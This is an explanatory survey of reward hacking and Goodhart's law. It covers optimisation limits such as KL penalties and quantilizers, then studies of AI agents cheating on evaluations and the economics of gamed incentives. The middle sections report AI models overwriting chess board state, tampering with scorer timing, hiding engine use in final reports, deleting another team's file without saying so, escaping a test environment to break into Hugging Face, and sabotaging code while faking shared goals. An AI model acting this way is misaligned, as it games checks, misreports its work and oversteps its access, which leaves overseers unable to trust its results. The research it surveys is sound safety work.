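where p(y) is the answer's probability under the original model and r(y) is its score. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the score as the evidence. A larger β gives the evidence less weight. Suppose a sound answer has probability 0.5 and a score of 1, while a strange one has probability 0.001 and a score of 3. With β = 1, the trained model gives the sound answer 68 times as often as the strange one. With β = 0.25, it gives the strange one six times as often.

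This prior describes which answers are usual, but not how reliable their scores are. It treats a brilliant answer and a worthless one the same if they are equally rare and have the same score. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly object that the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from the original where they can be confident of an improvement.

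*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation more directly. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the answers the original model would give, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one. No answer can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the original model gives a disastrous answer once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 1% gives it at most once in 1,000. Best-of-n similarly makes no answer more than n times as likely, but this limit rises with every extra answer the system generates.

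In the earlier example where a rare bad answer had the highest score, best-of-n raised the average true value from 0.74 to at most 0.84. A quantilizer that picks from the top half gives 0.88. Picking from the top tenth gives 0.80, and picking from the top fiftieth gives only 0.40, because all of those answers are bad. So the developer still has to choose the fraction q well, and the method protects against harm only if the original model rarely causes it.

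Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed what a developer can guarantee by knowing only the reward model's average error on the original model's answers. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on every answer, or an error of 1 on one answer in a hundred and none on the rest. They proved that, in the worst case, any method of choosing answers will fall short of a good policy by at least

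¼√(Cε²)

where ε² is the average squared error and C measures how rare the good policy's answers are under the original model. If the good policy always gives an answer that the original model gives one time in a hundred, C is 100. With ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is then at least 0.25, on a scale that could run from 0 to 1.

Best-of-n can come close to this limit if n is well chosen and the original model gives good answers often enough, but it gets worse once n is too large. Huang and colleagues proposed *inference-time pessimism*, which also generates many answers but uses a random acceptance rule to penalise χ² divergence from the original model. χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when rare answers become common. Making a one-in-a-thousand answer certain gives a KL divergence of 6.9 and a χ² divergence of 999. They proved that the method doesn't get worse as n grows. On GSM8K,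 a set of school arithmetic problems, accuracy rose and then fell with best-of-n as n grew, but did not fall with inference-time pessimism.

### Can caution make hacking worse?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that cautious early training can lead to more hacking later. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation at three values of β, the setting that keeps the model close to the original. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models. To measure hacking, they added up how far the ensemble's score exceeded accuracy on GSM8K, each taken relative to its starting level. The total was 31.1 for the least cautious version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most cautious.

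This is weak evidence. Three results would come out in rising order by chance one time in six. The KL penalty in the later training also depended on β, so the three versions differed in more than their early training. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that caution makes a model's answers less varied and so easier to push towards the reward models' errors. But their proof implies that a higher β makes the answers more varied, and they measured almost the same variety in all three versions. The damage total also leaves out every period when accuracy was ahead of the score, which was most of the time.

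A developer still shouldn't assume that caution in one stage of training carries over to the next. The later stage may use a different reward model, with errors that the earlier training didn't address.

### When the assumed errors are wrong

Shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse only if the analyst knows how large the errors are. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst believes the same is true of the errors. The shrinkage formula then halves every score, so an answer that scores 10 gets a forecast of 5. But suppose one answer in a hundred has an error with a standard deviation of 10. Almost all the highest-scoring answers will be from this group, and the true values of those that score 10 will average only about 0.1, far below the forecast of 5.

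Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, discussed this kind of failure in a 2019 forum post, "Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?" Demski had come to think that Bayesian methods don't fully beat even regressional Goodhart. As in Yudkowsky's objection to shrinkage, a strong optimiser will tend to select the options that a wrong prior most overvalues. A better prior, one that allowed for unusually noisy answers, would solve the problem in this example, but only because someone had thought of such answers beforehand.

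The right treatment of extreme scores also depends on where they come from. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) corrects the results of the online experiments that Meta uses to decide which changes to launch. Its method shrinks moderate results and barely changes extreme ones. With an error variance and a prior variance of 1, it takes 0.89 off an estimate of 2 but only 0.20 off an estimate of 20. This makes sense if the experiments' errors are measured well and a few changes really have very large effects. The same method would be dangerous for a reward model whose extreme scores are mostly mistakes.

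Mudd and colleagues also explain that shrinkage can handle a choice among many different product changes, but that a company needs a further correction if it tests one change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests. A developer would also need a further correction after having a noisy judge score one answer ten times and keeping the highest score.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a method that needs no prior. It calculates a confidence interval for the winner's true value that is valid however the candidates' errors are related. The interval is wide when many candidates score close to the winner and approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. But the user has to supply a limit on how often errors of a given size occur, and developers rarely have one for answers unlike any that people have rated.

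### Errors that survive splitting the data

Evaluating a choice on separate data, as double Q-learning does, removes errors due to noise but not errors built into the model. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from choosing policies with data. All but two used a predictive model to estimate the gains. Researchers commonly defended this by saying they had trained one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it. But a straight line fitted to a curved relationship will be wrong in much the same places whichever half of the data is used.

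More flexible models can have the same problem, because developers usually train them in a way that pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This shrinkage makes an option look better than it is if its true value is below zero. Even when both models are accurate on past data, an optimiser can choose options that both overvalue.

Bastani and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a programme that assigns refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They designed it so that no way of assigning people could beat a random one. The usual method still gave an estimated employment gain of about 60%, well within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies. This does not mean that the real programmes achieve nothing. After seeing the critique, one of the research teams produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model, to establish the gains more rigorously.

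Such estimates use the recorded outcomes of people whom the old policy happened to treat as the new one would, and weight those outcomes to represent everyone. They become very noisy when the two policies differ a lot. In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) therefore choose policies partly for their chance of passing a later significance test. The policy with the best chance makes only small changes to the old one. They note that KL and variance penalties in machine learning work similarly, though without a direct link to significance.

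In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Yuntao Bai and others also tried splitting the human ratings. They trained two reward models on separate halves, then used one to guide reinforcement learning and the other to measure the result. The gap between the two scores grew as the language model moved away from its starting point. But the reward models shared the same pretraining data, so they probably shared some errors, and the true gap may have been larger. New human ratings of the trained model's answers would expose errors that the reward models make but human raters don't.

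## Are reasoning models gaming their tests knowingly?

Some reasoning models seem to game their tests knowingly, at least some of the time. A *reasoning model* is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 about one of its plans to cheat, it said every time that the plan went against what the user wanted. On another task, it usually planned to cheat even when researchers had told it not to. But in a later experiment, a newer model stopped cheating at chess once researchers made the task clearer, so it may have misunderstood the rules.

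### Blind selection and strategic gaming

*Strategic gaming* is the part of adversarial Goodhart that requires knowledge. The agent represents the measure and acts to raise it in a way it knows goes against the measure's intended purpose. To represent the measure, an agent must have information about how it is scored, and its behaviour must depend on that information, but it doesn't need to be conscious. Blind selection, by contrast, needs no agent aiming at the score.

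Evolved programs, such as the digital organisms that passed Ofria's test, count as blind selection because they didn't know they were being tested. The program that steered its boat in circles in CoastRunners learned from its score, but it couldn't have known it was doing anything wrong. As METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out, it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for or how people meant the game to be played.

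Language models are trained on a lot of text about tests, cheating and what people want, so they could know when they are gaming a test. But they may not use that knowledge when they cheat. Training may have left them with a habit that doesn't depend on what they know, or they may have misread the task. Researchers have used four kinds of evidence to tell these explanations apart.

| Evidence | Habit left by training | Misread task | Strategic gaming |
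|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Doesn't mention the scoring | Treats the shortcut as allowed | Weighs the score against the intent |
| The model's judgement when asked | May condemn the act | Calls the act allowed | Condemns the act or denies it |
| Clearer instructions | Cheating continues | Cheating stops | Cheating may continue |
| New beliefs about what the grader rewards | No change | Little change if the intent is clear | Behaviour follows the grader |

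### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) cheat on ordinary work. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%, but the company's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0%, so models from one company can differ almost as much as models from rival companies.

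These rates measure how often an act occurs, whatever the reason for it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent could have been gaming the task or just careless.

User complaints suggest that this sort of carelessness bothers people more than reward hacking does. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may not notice a well-hidden shortcut, so the figures don't reliably show how common reward hacking is.

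In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, OpenAI found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat.

### What models say about their own cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks because they were harder or because it could read the whole scoring program. In one case o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program returned the correct answer that the scorer had already worked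 out, and interfered with the scorer's timing.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted.

The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the cheating when asked about it, but not whether it had considered the question before acting. The chain of thought is better evidence of that, because the model writes it beforehand. METR wrote a classifier to look for reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR's staff read the 15 highest-scoring cases that OpenAI sent back and confirmed that the classifier had found such reasoning. Since these were the most suspicious cases, they don't show how often o3 reasons this way.

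The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got more mixed results from newer models. In its cybersecurity tests, a model must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and the rules limit what it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

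When AISI asked the models about these attempts, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. The chain of thought often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 sets how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the action in question. But AISI also saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then go ahead. Those cases are the clearest examples of strategic gaming, but only some of the cheating AISI found.

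Reasoning that doesn't mention a grader is hard to interpret. The model may have acted from habit, or it may not have written down what influenced it. Reasoning that does mention a grader can also mislead, since a model that tries to please its grader might want reward or might be serving some other goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that "we can't tell what it is" is a better conclusion to draw from o3's reasoning late in training than the common one, which was that the model just wanted reward on the task in front of it.

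### What happens when the instructions are clearer

If a model cheats because it has misread the task, a clear instruction should stop it. METR tested this with o3 on a research task about making a program run faster, with 20 runs for each wording. With the original wording, o3 planned to cheat in 16 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended, the number was 19. The increase could easily be chance, but the request didn't help. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 runs, though METR concedes that the model may have realized the story was made up. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces some of these results.

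METR paid skilled humans more for better scores on its tasks and knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But the humans had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

In early 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research asked language models to beat a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some reasoning models tried to hack the game without encouragement, for example by changing the stored board position. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. The study became a well-known example of AI cheating, but the instruction to win left unclear whether the models were allowed to use their access to the computer this way.

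*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tests how much the wording matters by repeating a later chess experiment by Dean Valentine. The model is told that it is "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and that only a win scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then added a short file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out from its own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the file, used no engine in any of five games, and lost them all.

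Hoang then looked for the smallest change that would work, testing 41 wordings three times each and retesting the five most promising ten times each. The retest matters because the best of 41 wordings would probably owe some of its success to luck, as the optimizer's curse predicts. Replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten. A definition that read only "Your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

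This is good evidence that Astra had not understood the engine to be forbidden. It is also evidence against the idea that Astra would do anything for a high score, because it gave up near-certain wins once it read the definition. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that a system that needs such exact wording is dangerous anyway. Hoang could try 41 versions and see which worked, while someone with a real task has to get the wording right the first time. Both can be right, because Long's point is about safety and Hoang's is about what the model knew.

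A larger experiment, Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026), falls between o3 and Astra. It ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under it, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though eight models still passed some tasks by cheating and four cheated more than before. These instructions both clarified the rules and made cheating useless for passing, so the fall doesn't show that most of the cheating came from unclear rules. A model that had always understood the rules might also have stopped once cheating meant failure.

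### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to test for strategic gaming without relying on models' statements. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. If that belief changes, a reward-seeker should change its behaviour, whereas a model acting out of habit should behave as before.

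They changed the belief by training the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, because a capable model might have disbelieved the same information in a prompt or recognised a test. To keep the model from treating the grader's preferences as evidence of what users wanted, they trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. In one, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers completed tasks.

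The researchers tried the method on versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had made a promise to its supervisor and could complete the task only by breaking it.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
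| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds (log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p) in their main measurements because a difference in percentages has little room to grow when a rate is already near 0% or 100%. As training went on, o3 also sided more with the grader across 14 programming tests when the grader and another authority disagreed about neutral points of style, such as the type of quotation mark. Its choices changed comparatively little when the disagreement was between two other authorities, such as users and leadership.

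The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. In a model trained to cheat on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

This is the strongest evidence that reasoning models can game a measure strategically. A fixed habit of breaking promises would not have depended so heavily on what the grader rewarded, and the late version's chain of thought often made the choice explicit. But that version of o3 was not the one OpenAI released, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. The effect may also not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an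 open model with published versions from before and after training with automatic checkers, and did not find the effect.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A trick that fools one checker earns reward only on the tasks that use that checker. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 training attempts, spread evenly over tasks with different checkers. With ten tasks, a trick that works on one of them has 100 chances to earn reward, but with 100 tasks it has only ten. A model that works out what each checker tests for can earn reward on all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

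Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of argument into a mathematical framework. It measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work across tasks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result in a toy model, where sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first. Developers usually want varied training because it makes models more capable, so they can't simply avoid it.

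Training is still blind selection, but it may strengthen a strategy that takes the score into account. Wang and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when a model begins to treat the evaluator as separate from the task.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded, including sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' goals. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared.

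The shortcuts were the same, so the harm depended on how the model interpreted them. This is hard to explain if the model had learned only mechanical tricks, but it doesn't require a deliberate plan. The model may have learned from human writing that people who knowingly cheat tend to misbehave in other ways, and begun to act like them.

### Copying a colleague's shortcut

In November 2026, news reports said that 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The figures come from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a preprint by Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop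 and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had broken a stated rule, so misunderstanding is a weaker excuse here than it was in the chess case.

The headline comparison appears to come from teams whose shared record filled up as they worked. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on than others, which would lead several teammates to cheat on the same one even if none copied another. Vaid's controlled experiments are more informative. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that otherwise had none raised cheating from 44% to 96% in gpt-5.6-luna, the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

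Vaid then kept the code the same and changed only its label. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 68% when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, which suggests that they took an automatic check's verdict as permission to ignore the written rule. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. The record also showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass.

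Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller effect. They put 1,260 agents, from seven models, in teams of three with a scripted teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated. The rate was 66.2% when the teammate announced that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", and 55.7% when it said it had left the faulty test failing and reported it. These agents all had different tasks, so they couldn't copy the teammate's code, and no system had marked the teammate's work as accepted. Some models also cheated nearly always or never, which left the teammate little room to influence them.

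The excuse that cheating was normal spread between teammates more readily than the cheating itself. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal if their teammate had said so, compared with 3.4% if the teammate had been silent. This is another reason to distrust a model's stated reasons, since it may repeat a teammate's justification that had no influence on its own decision to cheat.

### Campbell's law or Goodhart's?

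Goodhart's law describes what happens to the scores whether or not the models know what they are doing. In the tests by Kouremetis, models passed 41.5% of tasks under the ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so the pass rate was no longer a good measure of skill.

The experiments on o3's beliefs are closer to Campbell's first law, about the pressure to corrupt an indicator. The late version of o3 did what it believed the grader rewarded, much as Campbell's police officers did what their superiors counted. But the officers had careers to protect, whereas METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests, so something like a stake in the result would be left over from training.

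The studies by Vaid and MacDiarmid are the best match for Campbell's second law, that an indicator damages the process it monitors. Goodhart's law doesn't cover the damage they found. In Vaid's study, an automatic check accepted bad code, the code went into the shared record, and later agents built on it. Most kept copying it even when they could see that the acceptance had been reversed. In MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic, training on tests that could be cheated made the model worse at unrelated work.

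Vaid also came close to testing Campbell's claim that the pressure on an indicator grows with its use. Among agents with no cheating to copy, 4 of 68 cheated when they weren't told how the system judged their work. When Vaid told another group that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the first group was told it was part of a team.

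## What have economists and social scientists made of the machine learning version?

Economists mostly see reward hacking as a familiar problem of incentives. Their models predict which qualities an AI system will neglect and how much gaming will degrade the data used to make a decision, but these predictions require figures that AI developers seldom have. Economists and data scientists also disagree about whether the solution is more measures or simpler ones.

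### Effort moves to what pays

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined a dispute over paying American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Most earlier economic models gave an employee only one task, so they could not represent the critics' argument. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, several tasks compete for the employee's attention, so paying for one draws attention away from the others.

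Campbell had described this happening in an employment office, but Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out when a bonus is worse than no bonus. In one example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes a remodelling job on time but not how much care he takes, and work done without care is worth nothing. The builder is happy to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. On a fixed fee, he divides them as the owner asks, but even a small bonus for speed leads him to spend all his time on speed. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the owner can measure the finishing date perfectly.

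The theory fits some real contracts. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of their sales in royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who neglects the restaurant's long-term value bears the loss, but a manager doesn't, so a bonus for sales would give the manager a reason to neglect it.

In George Baker's 1992 model, an employee knows better than the employer when effort is worthwhile. If pay depends on an imperfect measure, the employee works hardest when effort raises the measure most, which may not be when effort does the most good.

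### A distortion index for reward models

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* applies the multitask model to AI, with the reward model as the pay scheme and the AI system as the employee. Each quality of the system's work has a true weight w, which is its value to the designer, and a reward weight r, which is zero if the reward ignores it. The system divides a fixed amount of effort as if each quality had the weight

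λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ is the share of its behaviour that the reward drives. The rest follows what the designer wants. The *distortion index* of a quality is this effective weight divided by w.

Suppose a designer values clarity and accuracy equally, with w = 1 for each, but the reward model scores only clarity, with r = 2. If λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 1.5 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If effort e produces quality 2√e, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights. Clarity then gets 90% of the effort instead of 50%, and the total true value falls by about 11%.

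This loss is small because true value in the example is the sum of the two qualities. Even if the system ignored accuracy, the loss would be only 29%. If true value were the product of the two, an inaccurate answer would be worthless however clear it was. The 90 to 10 split would then reduce true value by 40%, and ignoring accuracy would reduce it to zero.

According to the paper, a designer can calculate the index before releasing a system. The reward weights come from the reward model, but the true weights have to come from experts or user studies. A designer who knew the true weights and could measure every quality would put those weights into the reward. The index is more useful when the designer knows that accuracy matters but can't measure it. Even then, every unmeasured quality gets the same index, 1 − λ, so the index can't show which of them the system will neglect most.

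The index can also wrongly indicate whether a quality gets too much or too little effort. According to the paper, a measured quality gets too little effort if its reward weight is below its true weight. But if the reward weight for clarity in the example is 0.5, its index is 0.75 and it still gets 69% of the effort, because the index for accuracy is even lower. The designer has to compare the indices with one another, not with 1.

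The paper goes too far in presenting reward hacking as inevitable whenever an evaluation produces fewer numbers than the work has qualities. A designer's overall satisfaction is a single number, and a reward equal to it would cause no distortion. The proof works because it assumes that the reward ignores some qualities altogether. This assumption, like a similar one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, fits automatic checkers better than reward models trained on human comparisons.

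A better argument is that AI agents with more tools are harder to check thoroughly, because tools can interact. With ten tools, there are 55 things to check, made up of the ten individual tools and 45 pairs. With a hundred tools, there are 5,050. If every pair matters, a developer who can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with a hundred.

The paper also suggests why a system might move from its "Goodhart regime" to its conjectured "Campbell regime". As the system becomes more capable, it gains less from extra effort on what the evaluation measures, and past some threshold it may gain more by producing work that is hard to evaluate. Greater capability could then leave the designer worse off. The proof is incomplete, and the paper reports no experiments.

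### When people game the algorithm

Economists and computer scientists have also studied the opposite case, in which people game a machine learning system that judges them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents would soon start buying books that nobody read.

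Their remedy is to choose a rule that anticipates how people will respond to it. Suppose successful pupils used to come from homes with more than 100 books, and a place at the school is worth the price of 50 books to any family. If the school requires 100 books, families with more than 50 will buy the rest. If it requires 150, only families that already had more than 100 will do so. The school admits the right pupils again, although many of their parents have to buy books just to qualify.

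Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of gaming has a simple form, as it does for books. For arbitrary costs, the problem is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. On spam-review data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of its cost. They also argued against relying on keeping the rule secret, because outsiders can often work it out from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) revisited the question of secrecy.

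Goodhart himself has contributed to this work by studying formulas that score people, such as those used for credit ratings. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that the data used to build the formula are honest and that people start to falsify their characteristics only when the formula comes into use. Suppose a lender's formula leads every applicant to raise their score by 1, at a cost of 0.5 each. The lender can subtract 1 from every score and predict as accurately as with honest data. But an applicant who stopped falsifying would now score 1 too low, so everyone keeps falsifying, at a cost of 0.5 each, and ends up with the same score as if no one had.

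Statisticians often penalise large weights so that a formula doesn't fit the noise in its data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this also reduces gaming, because people have less reason to falsify a characteristic with a small weight. But the lender doesn't bear the applicants' costs, so it chooses a weaker penalty than would be best for society. Averaging two formulas also reduces the costs. If the two would cause equal gaming and use none of the same characteristics, averaging them halves it.

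Their general method applies the Lucas critique. For each possible formula, the statistician works out how people would respond, adjusts the old data to match, and picks the formula that predicts best on the adjusted data. This requires knowing what it costs people to falsify their data, which is easier to estimate for a book than for a line on a loan application.

Subtracting the same amount from everyone works only if everyone games equally. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) let people differ in their ability to game, so a high figure may come from a good candidate or a skilled manipulator. Suppose natural behaviour and gaming ability are unrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, and that each person inflates their figure by their gaming ability times the weight the designer gives the figure. The table shows how accurately the designer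 can estimate natural behaviour after correcting for the average amount of gaming.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Commits in advance to the most accurate rule | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Re-estimates the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Keeps the weight that suited honest data | 1 | 1.00 |

The designer who keeps the original weight does no better than one who ignores the data. Re-estimating the weight to best fit the data that people actually produce amounts to ordinary shrinkage. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the designer should set the weight lower still, since this gives people less reason to game and so makes the data more informative. The designer then has to stick to this lower weight. With the weight at 0.59, a fresh analysis of the data would put the best weight at 0.74, but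 adopting it would bring the gaming back.

Their companion paper, *Muddled Information* (2019), offers a mechanism for Campbell's claim that the pressure on an indicator grows with its use. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about how good they are at gaming and less about how they would naturally behave. Similarly, if some companies prepare their models for an AI benchmark more than others do, attaching more importance to it could make scores reflect preparation more and ability less.

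### Peacocks, rats and strokes

In 2023 Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell, Dakota McCoy and Oliver Braganza proposed "proxy failure" as a general name for such problems in biology, society and AI. Braganza explains the idea in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023). According to one theory, peahens came to prefer large tails because a large tail indicated a fit male. Males with larger tails then had more offspring, and blind selection enlarged the tails until they became too much of a burden. Proxy failure can also be deliberate. When the French authorities in colonial Hanoi paid for rats' tails, residents cut off the tails, released the rats to breed, and even set up rat farms.

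The peacock may not belong in this group. The French authorities wanted fewer rats, but nobody set a goal for the peahen. Biologists have to infer one, and her choice of mate may serve her well by another standard, since her sons will inherit the tails that other peahens prefer. A theory that covers both cases has to be vague about whose objective the proxy fails to serve.

Braganza adds that pressure on a proxy doesn't always make it useless. A firm whose internal targets stop reflecting good work will lose business to its competitors, so managers have a reason to watch for the problem. But profit is itself a proxy for welfare, and competition does nothing to correct the gap between the two.

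Thomas (2019) collected cases from business and technology in the post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, and later expanded it into a paper with David Uminsky. At the American bank Wells Fargo, pressure to sell more products to each customer led to 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. YouTube treated viewing time as a sign of satisfaction, and a former YouTube engineer says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who distrust other media watch more YouTube.

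In one of Thomas's examples, the proxy was wrong from the start, without any gaming or selection. Researchers looked for information in medical records that would predict a stroke, and some of the best predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which causes strokes. The records showed only who had received a diagnosis, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care, a problem that protection against cheating would not have fixed.

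### Simpler measures or more of them?

Thomas recommends looking at many metrics without combining them into one score, and listening to the people affected. Braganza also thinks several proxies are almost always better than one, because a second can reveal damage caused by pursuing the first. If something else then suffers, the organisation can add a third. Researchers call this the "proxy treadmill", and one drawback is the added administration. Braganza's father, who worked in a hospital, saw administrators make up a growing share of the staff.

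The economist Daron Acemoglu instead recommends simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to a clearly defined field such as legal work. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, Acemoglu (2026) blames recent misbehaviour, including the break-in at Hugging Face, on relentlessly training models for user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark scores. Companies retrain a whole language model for each new skill, and he suspects that this distorts its behaviour elsewhere, although he says nobody can know for sure.

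In the multitask model, adding measures can reduce the total loss of value but draw effort away from whatever remains unmeasured. Suppose the designer in the earlier example values four qualities equally and gives each measured quality a reward weight of 2. Measuring one quality loses 13% of the true value, while measuring three loses less than 6%. But each unmeasured quality gets 8% of the effort when one is measured, and the only unmeasured quality gets less than 4% when three are. If that quality is essential, like the builder's care, the extra measures do harm. Dividing the original weight of 2 among the three measures avoids this, because the unmeasured quality then gets 11% of the effort.

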